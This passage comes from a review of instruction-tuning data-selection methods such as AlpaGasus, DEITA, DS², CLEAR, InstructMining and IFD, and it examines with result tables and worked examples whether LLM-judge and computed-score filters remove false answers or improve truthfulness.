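With Alpaca, models trained on the filtered data scored higher than those trained on random data, by 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger, but 2.1 and 1.8 points lower than those trained on the full pool. ChatGPT had chosen better-than-average examples, but on this exam the gain did not make up for discarding 82% of the data. On three other benchmarks, which test reasoning, reading comprehension and programming, training on the filtered data gave higher scores than training on the full pool, by less than a point on each.

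None of the tests Chen and colleagues ran measures truthfulness. Their appendices cover a different prompt for the final judge, Anthropic's Claude 2 as the filter, LLaMA 2 as the base model, a pool of answers by GPT-4 and a breakdown of results by skill. They include neither TruthfulQA nor any claim-by-claim check of the models' answers. AlpaGasus is good evidence that filtering can improve preference ratings, but, like LIMA, it does not contain the result the surveys cite it for.

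### Effects on human-written data and on code

Dolly tests the filter on answers with few of the obvious machine errors found in Alpaca. Only 2,996 of its roughly 15,000 examples scored 4.5 or higher, but GPT-4 still rated the models tuned on those examples above models tuned on all of Dolly. Filtering slightly lowered scores on the MMLU exam at 7B and slightly raised them at 13B.

The filter unintentionally removed a disproportionate share of programming examples. Chen and colleagues found 718 Alpaca examples that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#. The filter removed 88% of them, leaving 85, compared with 82% of the whole pool. GPT-4 rated the 7B AlpaGasus model equal to or better than the full-data model on 22 of 29 skills, but worse on the other seven, including coding.

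A single threshold can therefore change the mix of subjects as well as the quality of the answers, which complicates any later test of truthfulness. If a filter removed most of the medical examples and kept most of the recipes, the tuned model might do worse on medical questions even if every remaining answer was true.

### Grading several versions side by side

ChatGPT often gives thousands of examples the same score, which makes it hard to pick the best few thousand. DEITA ("Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Alignment"), from *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), deals with this by having the judge compare versions of one example. The team started with 2,000 Alpaca examples. ChatGPT rewrote each instruction five times, making it more complex each time, and then ranked and scored all six versions in a single request. The team trained a LLaMA 7B model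 on these scores to predict the complexity of any instruction, which was much cheaper than sending the whole pool to ChatGPT.

They built a second scorer for response quality in the same way. DEITA multiplies the predicted quality, $q$, by the predicted complexity, $c$, to get a combined score, $s = q \times c$. An excellent answer to an easy request ($q = 5$, $c = 2$) scores 10, while a good answer to a harder request ($q = 4$, $c = 4$) scores 16. The program then takes examples in order from the highest score, skipping any that are too similar to those it has already taken, until it has as many as the developer wants.

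The quality scorer has a weakness in judging truthfulness. Liu and colleagues describe the five rewriting steps as mainly adding details and improving helpfulness, relevance, depth and creativity, and their list does not include correcting errors. If ChatGPT invented one of the added details, the more elaborate version could still rank higher, and the scorer would learn to prefer it.

Liu and colleagues tested each method by using it to select 6,000 examples, tuning LLaMA 13B on them and evaluating the result on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. They selected from two pools, one of 300,000 examples from datasets used to train leading open models and one of 100,000 from weaker sources, including Alpaca and Dolly.

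| Method of selection | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Direct scoring by ChatGPT, from a sample of 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| DEITA's quality scorer, from a sample of 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| DEITA's quality scorer, from the whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Direct scoring, the AlpaGasus method, did worse than random selection in both pools. Chen and colleagues used different pools and tests, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But whether a simple ChatGPT filter beats random selection clearly depends on the setting.

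In the weaker pool, picking the longest responses worked almost exactly as well as using DEITA's quality scorer. The scorer had a clearer lead in the stronger pool. GPT-4 may reward length on MT-Bench, or longer training answers may teach more, but we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. Either way, much of what the quality scorer measured in the weaker pool could have been length.

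### Correcting scores with the help of similar examples

Judges also make mistakes and disagree with one another. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) had three models rate 300,000 examples from five datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, from 0 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model of similar size gave a very large share of the examples a 3, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini spread its scores more widely.

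Pang and colleagues' method, DS², treats the judge's score as a noisy reading of a true score that nobody has observed. It describes the noise with a table of probabilities, the score transition matrix:

$$T_{ij}=P(\text{judge's score}=j \mid \text{true score}=i)$$

A perfect judge would have 1s on the diagonal of this table and 0s elsewhere. DS² estimates the table without human ratings. It assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbors, the examples most similar in meaning by an automatic measure, share the same true score. Under that assumption, any disagreement among the judge's scores for the three is error. DS² counts how often each pattern of agreement and disagreement occurs and uses the counts to estimate both the table and the distribution of true scores.

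It then works out how many of the $N_i$ examples with score $i$ are probably wrong:

$$\tilde N_i \approx N_i\left(1-\frac{T_{ii}\,p_i}{\tilde p_i}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated share of examples whose true score is $i$, and $\tilde p_i$ is the share to which the judge gave that score. Suppose the judge gave a 5 to 10% of a pool of 100,000 examples, only 5% deserve it, and the judge recognizes a true 5 in 80% of cases. The fraction is 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.4, so about 6,000 of the 10,000 top scores are probably wrong. DS² looks for them among the examples whose scores agree least with those of their neighbors, and moves those scores toward the neighbors' scores. A further adjustment stops it from pulling too many good examples down to 3.

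This can repair random mistakes, such as a low score for one of several nearly identical translations, but it is less suited to false statements. "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928" and the same sentence with 1938 are almost the same in meaning by most automatic measures, so DS² would treat them as deserving the same score. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in wording can change whether an answer is correct. They reply that their scores also cover qualities such as rarity and informativeness, which makes correctness less decisive. That is a reasonable defense of a general quality filter, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to remove false answers. The method also cannot correct an error that the judge makes about all the neighbors.

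With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, correcting its scores raised the trained model's average over five benchmarks from 60.2 to 61.4. Training on a random selection of the same size (10,000 examples) gave an average of 57.4, and training on the full pool gave 57.7. MMLU scores differed little: 64.0 with the corrected selection, 63.4 with random data, 63.5 with the full pool and 64.1 for the base model before tuning.

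In later work with the same correction method, *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared high- and low-scoring data directly. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 131,247 examples with corrected scores of 3 to 5, and separately on 123,786 examples with scores of 0 to 2. The model scored 64.1 on MMLU before tuning, 62.3 after tuning on the high-scoring data, and 52.7 after tuning on the low-scoring data. The low-scoring data thus considerably damaged exam performance, although it led to a better result on TruthfulQA than the high-scoring data.

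Mistral 7B showed a similar gap on MMLU, 58.4 against 47.5, but each figure comes from one training run. When Yang and colleagues tuned Mistral on the full pool twice, changing only the random seed, the two MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 10.5 points. The gap is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The Llama result is more trustworthy because Llama's two runs on the full pool were much closer together.

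### Filtering by confidence

*Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chen and Mueller, 2024) introduces CLEAR ("Confidence-based LLM Evaluation And Rectification"), which replaces the quality score with an estimate of confidence. CLEAR is designed for specialized tasks where no stronger judge may be available, so the model to be tuned does the filtering.

CLEAR first has the model write several answers to a training request. A program checks whether they agree in meaning with the target answer, and the model also rates its confidence that the target is good. CLEAR combines the two results into a score between 0 and 1 and drops examples that score below a threshold. The developer then tunes the model on the rest. An optional second stage tries to repair the dataset. The tuned model writes a new answer to each request, and the original model compares it with the old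 target. If the original model rates the new answer as better with a confidence above 0.8, the new answer replaces the old one, and the developer tunes the model again.

Chen and Mueller tested CLEAR by damaging 20% of the training answers in three datasets. In SQuAD and DROP, where the model answers questions about a passage, they replaced the correct answer with a random sentence from that passage. In the third, a set of emails to classify, they swapped answers between examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on undamaged test questions.

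| Model and training data | SQuAD | Emails | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, damaged data | 64.5 | 43.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-3.5, after filtering | 81.5 | 46.7 | 71.7 |
| GPT-3.5, after filtering and correction | 81.9 | 56.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, damaged data | 49.9 | 50.7 | 44.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, after filtering | 59.9 | 49.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, after filtering and correction | 71.4 | 52.3 | 50.5 |

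Filtering helped in five of the six cases, sometimes by a wide margin. Unlike a preference test, this experiment measures whether answers are correct, and it shows that removing wrong training answers can make a model more accurate, though only in a favorable setting. Here, a random sentence is usually an obvious mistake, and the correct answer to a SQuAD or DROP question can be worked out from the passage, so the model does not have to know facts such as whether Fleming made his discovery in 1928 or 1938.

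Chen and Mueller set the threshold at the median confidence, so the filter removed half of each dataset, though only a fifth was damaged. Even if it caught every damaged example, it also removed more than a third of the undamaged examples. The main results include no random baseline of the same size, but about 20% of the answers in a random half of the data would still have been damaged.

Confidence is a riskier guide to facts about the world. If a model has learned the myth about watermelon seeds, its own answers will agree with a training answer that repeats the myth, and the example will probably pass the filter. If the training answer gives the correct birthplace of an obscure botanist, the model's own answers will vary, and the filter may drop the example. CLEAR thus selects partly for answers the model already tends to give, only some of which are true.

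### A separate score for truthfulness

Some later systems have the judge score truthfulness explicitly. To generate training data with *TCIA* ("Task-Centric Instruction Augmentation"), Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) had several commercial models answer each instruction. GPT-4.1 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on general quality, helpfulness, instruction following, uncertainty and truthfulness, and they kept the answer with the highest average.

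The truthfulness prompt is much more specific than the single word "accuracy". The judge must look for statements that conflict with established knowledge, the instruction or input, or other parts of the answer. A score of 5 means the answer contains no hallucination, and a 1 means it is entirely unreliable.

Averaging weakens this safeguard, because high scores on other criteria can make up for a low truthfulness score. Suppose GPT-4.1 scores two answers to the same request as follows.

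| Property | Detailed answer with a small error | Plain, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| General quality | 5 | 3 |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
| Instruction following | 5 | 4 |
| Uncertainty | 3 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.0 |

TCIA would keep the detailed answer despite its error. A minimum truthfulness score would prevent this, but the filter has none. It keeps one answer per instruction even if all the candidates contain errors.

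On the uncertainty scale, "I don't know" gets a 3, the same as a confident answer with minor mistakes. The confident answer will usually score higher on helpfulness and instruction following, so the filter will tend to select it. A developer who wanted a model to admit ignorance would have to change the scale.

Ma and colleagues compare three ways of generating instructions and apply the same filter to the answers. They report that TCIA improves performance on four tasks related to online meetings, but they include no model tuned on unfiltered answers. The experiment therefore does not show whether using the truthfulness score made any model more truthful.

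### How well judges recognize false statements

All these filters depend on how well the judge can tell good training answers from bad ones. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, compared a judge with human labels while studying how to add new documents to a model's knowledge. To clean a set of test questions based on two technical manuals, they had Llama 3.1 70B rate each question and its reference answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and dropped every pair that scored below 10.

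Human experts labeled 100 of the pairs, 50 from each manual, and marked 24 as ill-formed. The judge had removed 17 of those 24 (about 71%). Overall, it removed 26% of the pairs from one manual and 32% from the other. If it removed the labeled pairs at the same rates, it also removed about 12 of the 76 sound ones.

"Ill-formed" here meant vague, incomplete or impossible to understand without missing context, rather than false. Such faults are often visible in the text, but a wrong date in a clear sentence looks just like a right one. So 71% is probably too high an estimate of the share of false answers a similar filter would catch.

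Judges do much better when they are given the correct answer. Bhushan and colleagues also gave Llama 3.3 70B the reference answers and had it mark models' answers right or wrong. On 76 answers that a model had written from memory, it agreed with the human majority 84% of the time and accepted only 4 of the 43 answers that people had marked wrong. On 35 answers based on retrieved passages, it agreed 97% of the time and accepted none of the wrong ones. A filter for training data rarely has a reference answer, because the only answer available is the one it is supposed to check.

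Yang and colleagues' main project shows that form is much easier to fix than content. They used GPT-4o-mini to combine low-scoring examples into 54,888 new ones, check each for problems such as an unclear question or missing context, and revise it until it passed or the attempts ran out. They then checked 30 of the results by hand. The question was clear in 28 and the context was complete in 28, but the answer was consistent and faithful to the source material in only 18. Thirty examples are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is large.

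Direct scores can also fail to separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Chen and Mueller give an example in which GPT-3.5 scored both answers 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, although CLEAR's confidence estimate distinguished them. This one example doesn't show how common the problem is.

The evidence on length and style is suggestive but indirect. In AlpaGasus, ChatGPT took points off correct answers for being short, and in one pool, picking the longest responses matched DEITA's quality scorer. To measure the bias properly, researchers would have to vary an answer's length or tone without changing its facts, and none of these studies does that. People have similar preferences. In an example from Pang and colleagues, GPT-4 gave a 5 to a one-sentence answer about a canoe on a lake, while human raters gave it a 3 because they thought it lacked detail.

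In Pang and colleagues' other example, the question is which part of Donald Trump's body a gunshot injured in 2024, and the answer is "Donald Trump has not been shot." GPT-4 gave this a 5, but human raters gave it a 1, since the bullet hit Trump's ear. The shooting probably took place after the end of GPT-4's training data, in which case the false answer would have been consistent with that data. DS² did flag the score as a likely mistake, so its comparison with neighboring examples can sometimes catch a factual error. A newer judge would have the shooting in its training data but would still lack information about later events, unless it could search for them.

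LLM judges have the same difficulty with obscure facts as with recent ones. A judge that never learned when a minor botanist died cannot tell the right year from a wrong one, and it may score the answer higher for being specific. An LLM filter is therefore likely to remove errors about famous people and events more reliably than errors about little-known ones. A more knowledgeable judge would narrow this gap, but it would still lack information about which facts the base model had learned, as a human expert would.

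## Selection by rules and computed scores: predicting which data will train well

Filtering by rules or computed scores is cheaper than having experts or LLM judges evaluate each answer. A rule might set a minimum length, for example, and a score might be computed from the probabilities a language model assigns to the words in an example. Developers can run such a filter on millions of examples and see exactly why it kept each one, but most of these rules and scores are not directly related to whether an answer is true.

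### Hand-written rules

LIMA's length limits and its ban on first-person answers are typical hand-written rules. Another common rule removes near-duplicates. *AbsInstruct* (2024), which aims to teach models about abstract concepts, adds a new example to its dataset only if the example's ROUGE-L similarity to every earlier one is below 0.7, a rule taken from Alpaca. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

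AbsInstruct also has a keyword rule that catches some false answers. GPT-4 wrote explanations of how a particular word relates to a broader concept, but sometimes it explained a different word in the sentence instead. The rule discards any explanation that leaves out the word or the concept. Checking for missing keywords can reveal this kind of mistake, but not one like a wrong date.

The best-known filter of this kind comes from Lee, Hunter and Ruiz (2023), in *Platypus*, one of the four studies in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. They built their dataset in four steps:

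1. They collected questions from 11 public datasets, mostly on science, mathematics and logic. From two datasets with broader coverage, they took only examples that matched keywords for these subjects.
2. They removed instructions that repeated another instruction word for word.
3. They converted each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed instructions whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of 80% to another's. In both this step and the previous one, they kept whichever example had the longer answer.
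4. They compared the remaining questions with the test questions of the benchmarks they planned to use, inspected the close matches by hand, and removed them.

About 25,000 questions remained, of which a language model had written roughly a tenth.

None of these steps checks whether an answer is correct. If one example answers the penicillin question with "Alexander Fleming, in 1928" and another with a long paragraph that gives the wrong year, 1938, the third step keeps the paragraph. Lee and colleagues prefer longer answers because they probably contain fuller explanations or worked solutions, which is sensible for mathematics. Questions that score as close matches can also have different answers. In one of their examples, two such questions rotate the same region, one about the x-axis and the other about the y-axis, giving volumes of 2π/15 and π/6.

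The fourth step removes training examples that resemble test questions, which protects the evaluation rather than improving the data. Lee and colleagues found 77 near-exact copies of test questions in their main mathematics source. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) shows that training on reworded benchmark questions raises a model's score, even on other questions from the same benchmark. The check can also remove a false answer by accident. One example, discarded because it resembled a test question, names the epidermis as the body's largest organ, where the test has "skin". Lee and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms, but the epidermis is only the skin's outer layer.

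### InstructMining: quality as low loss

Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, judge data by its effect on a model. If a model tuned on a dataset predicts a set of good reference answers well, they consider the dataset good. They write this hypothesis as

$$Q_{D\mid M,S}\;\propto\;-L(M_{ft},D_{eval})$$

where $Q$ is the quality of dataset $D$, $M$ the base model, $S$ the training settings, $M_{ft}$ the tuned model and $D_{eval}$ the reference set. $L$ is the loss from supervised fine-tuning, here measured on answers that the model has not trained on. The lower the loss, the higher the quality. Cao and colleagues take the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis as their starting point, so they expect the data to teach a manner of answering and not new facts.

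The reference set is 80 instructions from the public Self-Instruct collection, with answers by GPT-4. "Quality" therefore means how well the data prepares a model to predict what GPT-4 would write. If GPT-4 gave a false answer, a model would get a lower loss by predicting the same answer. Even if all 80 answers were true, the loss would mostly reflect wording and structure, because a date is only one token in an answer that may run to hundreds.

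Tuning a model to evaluate every possible dataset would take far too long, so Cao and colleagues looked for a way to predict the loss. They computed nine indicators:

| Indicator | What it measures | In the final rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | tokens in the request | no |
| Output length | tokens in the answer | no |
| Reward score | how much a small model trained on human preferences favors the answer | yes |
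| Perplexity | how surprising the answer's words are to a language model | no |
| Lexical diversity | how varied the vocabulary is | no |
| Neighbor distance | how different the example is from similar ones in the dataset | no |
| Naturalness | whether a person might naturally say this | yes |
| Coherence | whether the answer follows on from the request | yes |
| Understandability | whether the answer is understandable | yes |

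The last three come from UniEval, a model for evaluating generated text, and run from 0 to 1.

To connect the indicators with loss, Cao and colleagues made 129 training sets of 1,000 examples each by mixing Alpaca, OpenAssistant (conversations written by volunteers), Stack Exchange and wikiHow in random proportions. They tuned a copy of Llama 2 7B on each set and measured its loss on the 80 reference answers. A linear regression on the results gave this rule:

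$$\log L \propto 0.0274+0.4421\,Und-0.1520\,Coh-0.3212\,Nat-0.0078\,Rew$$

Here $Rew$ is the reward score, $Und$ understandability, $Nat$ naturalness and $Coh$ coherence. A lower value from the rule predicts a lower loss, so a minus sign before a term means more of that property is better. For example, one of the 129 sets had average scores of 1.126 for reward, 0.867 for understandability, 0.829 for naturalness and 0.961 for coherence. The rule gives −0.0104, which corresponds to a predicted loss of 0.990, and the measured loss was 0.980.

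The rule accounts for about half the variation in loss among the 129 sets ($R^2 = 0.522$). The coherence term could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.24$), and the understandability term unexpectedly implies that easily understood answers make worse training data. Cao and colleagues suspect that translation tasks made the UniEval model's scores unreliable. Another likely reason is that naturalness and understandability are so closely correlated across the sets that a regression can't easily separate their effects. The sets also differ mainly in how much of each source they contain, so the regression may have learned which of four sources most resembles GPT-4's writing rather than how to recognize a good answer.

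### A wrong date under the rule

Suppose the answer to the penicillin question is "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, after he noticed that a mold had killed bacteria on a culture plate." The table gives invented scores for this answer and for versions with the date changed to 1938.

| Version | Rew | Und | Nat | Coh | Rule's value (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct date | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.0238 |
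| Wrong date, same reward score | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.0238 |
| Wrong date, reward score one point lower | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.0160 |
| Wrong date, reward score one point lower, more natural wording | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.0256 |

The wrong year doesn't make the sentence less natural, coherent or understandable, so only the reward score could reflect the error. The reward model has just 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences, so its score may well not change. If the score does drop by a full point, the rule's value changes by 0.0078, which a gain of 0.03 in naturalness more than offsets.

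The reward term matters more than its small coefficient suggests, because reward scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. When Cao and colleagues dropped it and refitted the rule, the loss of the model trained on the selected data rose by 0.030 on Self-Instruct. Dropping understandability raised the loss slightly more, and dropping either of the other two terms raised it less. But the reward score, like a helpfulness grade, mixes accuracy with everything else people like in an answer.

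The examples that Cao and colleagues print fit this pattern. One asks for the name of the entire range of wavelengths of electromagnetic waves, and the response is "Electromagnetic spectrum." The answer is correct but gets a middling score, and they comment that it lacks suitable interaction with the user. A chatty response to another task gets a much better score. It begins by confirming that it has understood the task, then explains at length why a product review is negative.

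### What the rule selected

Cao and colleagues then applied the rule to two pools they had not used to fit it: Dolly and a sample of 100,000 examples from OpenOrca, half with answers by GPT-4 and half with answers by GPT-3.5. They used a program called BlendSearch to search for the best number of examples to keep, between 512 and 10,000, which led them to keep the top 2,532 from OpenOrca. They measured loss on Self-Instruct and on the opening questions of MT-Bench, again with answers by GPT-4.

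| Training data | Loss on Self-Instruct | Loss on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca, top 1,000 | 0.958 | 0.711 |
| OpenOrca, random 1,000 | 1.001 | 0.746 |
| OpenOrca, top 2,532 (search) | 0.973 | 0.699 |
| OpenOrca, top 20,000 | 0.991 | 0.730 |
| OpenOrca, random 20,000 | 0.991 | 0.751 |
| Dolly, top 1,000 | 1.0429 | 0.7964 |
| Dolly, random 1,000 | 1.0409 | 0.8215 |
| Dolly, top 2,648 (search) | 1.0160 | 0.7746 |
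| Dolly, top 10,000 | 1.0371 | 0.8001 |
| Dolly, random 10,000 | 1.0356 | 0.8086 |

On OpenOrca, the top 1,000 examples clearly beat a random 1,000. The 0.043 difference on Self-Instruct means the model gave each token of GPT-4's answers about 4% more probability on average. On Dolly, the top 1,000 did slightly worse than a random 1,000 on Self-Instruct but better on MT-Bench. The pattern was the same with 10,000 examples.

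The search results are harder to judge. BlendSearch chose the number of examples that gave the lowest loss on MT-Bench, so the low MT-Bench loss of 0.699 is not an independent test. There is also no random set of 2,532 examples for comparison.

The rule may have succeeded on OpenOrca simply because it favoured answers written by GPT-4. In an appendix, Cao and colleagues report tuning the same model on 1,000 random examples from the GPT-4 half. The losses were 0.955 and 0.712, almost the same as with the rule's top 1,000. With examples from the GPT-3.5 half, they were 1.028 and 0.751. A developer could therefore have matched the rule by picking at random from GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's answers may well be better, but they also resemble the reference answers, because GPT-4 wrote both.

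Low loss doesn't guarantee correct answers. As an example of their tuned model's reasoning ability, Cao and colleagues print an answer that has a pole's shadow pointing east just after sunrise, when it would point west, away from the sun. In a sample of its ability in science, the model attributes the central dogma of molecular biology to Crick and Watson's 1953 paper on DNA, but Crick first set it out in a 1957 lecture. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that loss and question-answering benchmarks sometimes disagree, and suggest that loss has more to do with how a model interacts with people. They report TruthfulQA scores but didn't use them to fit the rule or choose the data.

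### Instruction-following difficulty

InstructMining needs several extra models to score the data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, use only the model they intend to tune. They measure how much the instruction helps the model predict the answer, and call the result the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score:

$$\text{IFD}(Q,A)=\frac{s(A\mid Q)}{s(A)}$$

Here $s(A\mid Q)$ is the average loss on the answer's tokens when the model predicts each one from the instruction $Q$ and the earlier answer tokens, and $s(A)$ is the average loss when it predicts them from the earlier answer tokens alone. If the instruction halves the loss, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means the instruction hardly helps the model predict the answer. Dividing by $s(A)$ is meant to correct for answers that are hard to predict in any context, such as those with unusual vocabulary.

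The team first tunes the model briefly on 1,000 varied examples to give it a basic ability to follow instructions. The team then scores the whole pool and discards examples that score above 1, because an instruction that makes its own answer harder to predict probably doesn't match that answer. From the rest, it keeps the highest-scoring examples, usually the top 5 or 10%, on the theory that the model has the most to learn from them.

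This preference for difficulty could favor false answers. For the short answer "Alexander Fleming, in 1928," suppose the tokens other than the year have a total loss of 2.0 with the question and 8.0 without it. The model gives 1928 a probability of 0.90 with the question and 0.10 without it, and gives 1938 a probability of 0.02 in both cases.

| Answer | Total loss with the question | Total loss without it | IFD |
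|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Fleming, in 1928 | 2.1 | 10.3 | 0.20 |
| Alexander Fleming, in 1938 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 0.50 |

Totals give the same ratio as averages because both versions of the loss cover the same tokens. The false answer scores higher because the question leads the model to assign more probability to a different year. A filter that keeps the highest scores below 1 is therefore more likely to keep the false answer. A true fact that the model never learned would raise the score in much the same way. One token affects the score less in a long answer, so the effect could be small in practice. Li and colleagues did not test for it.

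The evaluation mainly measured preferences. GPT-4 preferred a LLaMA 7B model tuned on the top 5% of Alpaca to the official Alpaca model. Three people compared the two models on 100 instructions, and by majority vote the filtered model won 49 times and lost 26 times. With ChatGPT as judge, models trained on random subsets did worse than the official model, and those trained on low-IFD examples did worst. The IFD score therefore helped predict which examples produce well-liked answers. On the MMLU exam, however, the filtered model scored 36.5 and the official one 41.7. With a second data pool, WizardLM, the model trained on the top 10% scored 33.1 on MMLU, and the model trained on all the data scored 37.8.

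Later studies of IFD had mixed results. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that IFD and several other selection methods improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but that training on the full pool remained better on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions. In *Low-Confidence Gold*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned Mistral 7B on examples from Alpaca. The model scored 3.96 on MT-Bench when the examples were chosen by a version of IFD that uses a small model for scoring, and 4.31 when 6,000 were chosen at random. Developers still use the score. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) describes discarding examples that score 1 or more and keeping the top tenth of the rest, about 1.75 million examples. In translation, the source text is part of the request, so a high score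 is less likely to reflect a fact that the model doesn't know.

### The longest answers

The simplest computed score is the length of the answer. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, sorted Alpaca by length and tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model won 46.3% of comparisons against one tuned on LIMA and lost 28.3%. It also beat a model tuned on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had scored highest, the method used in AlpaGasus. ChatGPT had scored most of the longest examples at 3.5, below the AlpaGasus threshold of 4.5, so the two methods selected largely different data.

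Because LLM judges tend to favor long answers, Zhao and colleagues checked whether length alone explained the result. They forced models trained on the full pool and on the AlpaGasus selection to write at least 150 tokens, which made their answers about as long as the longest-answer model's. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 still preferred the longest-answer model. People who were told to ignore length chose it over the full-pool model in 71% of 425 comparisons. So the model seems to have learned something from the longer training answers that readers value beyond length, perhaps structure or detail. These comparisons did not measure whether the details were true.

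The advantage also depends on the base model. In their experiments with low-scoring data, Yang and colleagues used several computed scores to select 54,888 examples from the same pool of 123,786. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

| Method of selection | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Longest answers | 42.7 | 57.0 |
| Perplexity | 45.4 | 52.4 |
| Neighbor distance | 46.3 | 52.8 |
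| IFD | 42.2 | 49.8 |

Choosing the longest answers gave the best result of these five methods for Llama and the second worst for Mistral. Each figure comes from one training run, and Mistral's results vary widely between runs. Mistral scored 25.4 on MMLU after training on the longest answers, about the level of random guessing, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. IFD may have performed consistently poorly because it was selecting from the low-scoring pool, where a high IFD score may more often mean that the answer doesn't fit the request than that the example is usefully difficult. Even so, no computed score in this group beat random selection for both models.

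### Answer length relative to the prompt

Several researchers measure an answer's length relative to the request instead of its length alone. Shang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder the Better*, include this ratio in a measure of difficulty. They reason that a short request with a long answer gives the model little context, so it must rely more on what it already knows. Their method uses a reward model to discard 80% of Alpaca, then halves what remains twice, using two sets of difficulty scores. Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on the resulting 5%, scored 39.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It scored 37.0% when tuned on a random subset of the same size and 32.8% when tuned on all of Alpaca. Because the method combines many scores, these results don't show how much the ratio contributed.

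A study published in October 2026 tests the ratio separately. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple metrics:

- length, the number of tokens in the whole example;
- response ratio, the number of answer tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens;
- semantic density, which is higher when the answer uses rarer words;
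- alignment, the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer.

For each metric, they sorted the examples from lowest to highest score and split the list into three bins with about the same number of tokens. They then tuned a separate model on each bin. With two base models (Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two large collections of language tasks (Natural Instructions and FLAN), this took 48 training runs. Each run's bin came from a random tenth of the training data, which was roughly 275,000 examples before it was split. At 12 points during each run, they measured the model's perplexity on held-out answers and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade its answers to 100 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

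Response ratio was the most reliable predictor. For both models and both datasets, training on the bin with the highest ratios led to lower perplexity than training on the other two. Higher grades also tended to go with lower perplexity, but much less clearly, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. Alignment looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN its middle bin did best. Response ratio probably explains this difference. Necula and colleagues found that 48.7% of the examples with the highest response ratios fell into the top alignment bin on Natural Instructions, whereas 49.2% fell into the middle one on FLAN. When they removed those examples from FLAN and sorted the rest by alignment again, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the highest alignment hardly changed the results for response ratio.

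How the team divided the data may explain much of this. The bins contain equal numbers of tokens, but the model learns mainly by predicting the answers. In FLAN's top bin for response ratio, the median prompt has 44 tokens and the median answer 24.5. In the other two bins combined, the medians are 113.5 and 3. By these medians, answers make up about a third of the tokens in the top bin and less than 3% in the others, so a model trained on the top bin gets over ten times as much training on answers for the same number of tokens. That is useful to know when computing time is limited, but it concerns the amount of training rather than the quality of the answers.

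Necula and colleagues did not measure whether the training answers were true or whether the tuned models made fewer false claims. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the datasets' own answers. Claude's grading instructions mention factual accuracy, but Claude had no reference answers and gave a single grade that also covered relevance, completeness and clarity. They used one random seed and studied only the early part of training. They also advise against using any one metric as a universal filter, since response ratio can undervalue correct and useful short answers.

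Training on examples with a high response ratio could even make a model less truthful. Some of the high-ratio examples in FLAN ask for a news article based on a few highlights. The target article contains names, figures and quotations that the prompt doesn't supply, so the model learns to produce such details whether or not it has any basis for them. The reverse task, writing highlights for a given article, has a low ratio, and its prompt contains the facts the model needs.

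## Filtered, random and full data compared on truthfulness benchmarks

Two of the four studies that the surveys cite, InstructMining and Platypus, report TruthfulQA scores. Only InstructMining compares filtered data with random data from the same pool, and there training on the random data led to scores at least as high.

### InstructMining and Platypus

Cao and colleagues tested their models on the benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face used to rank open models. Its TruthfulQA score is the multiple-choice score MC2. Llama 2 7B scored 38.76 before tuning and 48.26 after tuning on the 10,000 OpenOrca examples that the InstructMining rule ranked highest. The same model scored 51.58 after tuning on 10,000 random examples from the same pool, so the 9.5-point gain with the selected examples is not strong evidence for careful selection.

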